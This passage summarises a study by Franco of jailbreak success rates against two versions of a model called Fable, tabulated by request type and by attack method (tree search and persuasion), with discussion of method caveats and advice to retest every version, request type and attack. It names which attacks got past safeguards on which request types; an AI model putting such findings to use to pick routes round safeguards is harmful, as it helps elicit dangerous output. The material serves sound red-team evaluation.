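A repair or a new version can also create failures that the old one didn't have. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which found Fable 5.1 less robust overall than Fable 5, also breaks down the results by type of request. Here are the success rates for five of the ten types:

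| Type of request | Tree search: Fable 5 | Tree search: Fable 5.1 | Persuasion: Fable 5 | Persuasion: Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.2% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Criminal and economic | 2.9% | 11.3% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| Ethical and social | 8.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Privacy | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

On child safety requests, the success rate of tree search nearly halved, which Franco highlights as evidence that targeted repairs work. But persuasion, which had almost never worked on these requests, began to succeed about as often as tree search. With the two attacks combined, the success rate hardly changed, falling from 5.15% to 5.02%. Franco has no information about whether Anthropic had targeted this weakness.

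Changes in the method, including the newer attacker model, could account for part of these differences. In the tree searches on Fable 5.1, the attacker model also selected which answers went to the judges, whereas a separate model did this for Fable 5. The judges confirmed 94% of the selected answers for Fable 5.1 and 60% for Fable 5. The selection was apparently stricter for Fable 5.1, so it may have filtered out more successful attacks and made the fall in child-safety failures look larger than it was.

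Neither change easily explains why tree search became less successful on child safety but far more successful on criminal and economic requests. The pattern of weaknesses probably shifted between versions, though the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would help to settle this, but Franco hasn't done so. Franco advises operators to repeat attack tests for every version and every type of request. The child-safety results suggest that they should also repeat them with every type of attack, since testing with tree search alone would have shown a large improvement and missed the sharp decline under persuasion.
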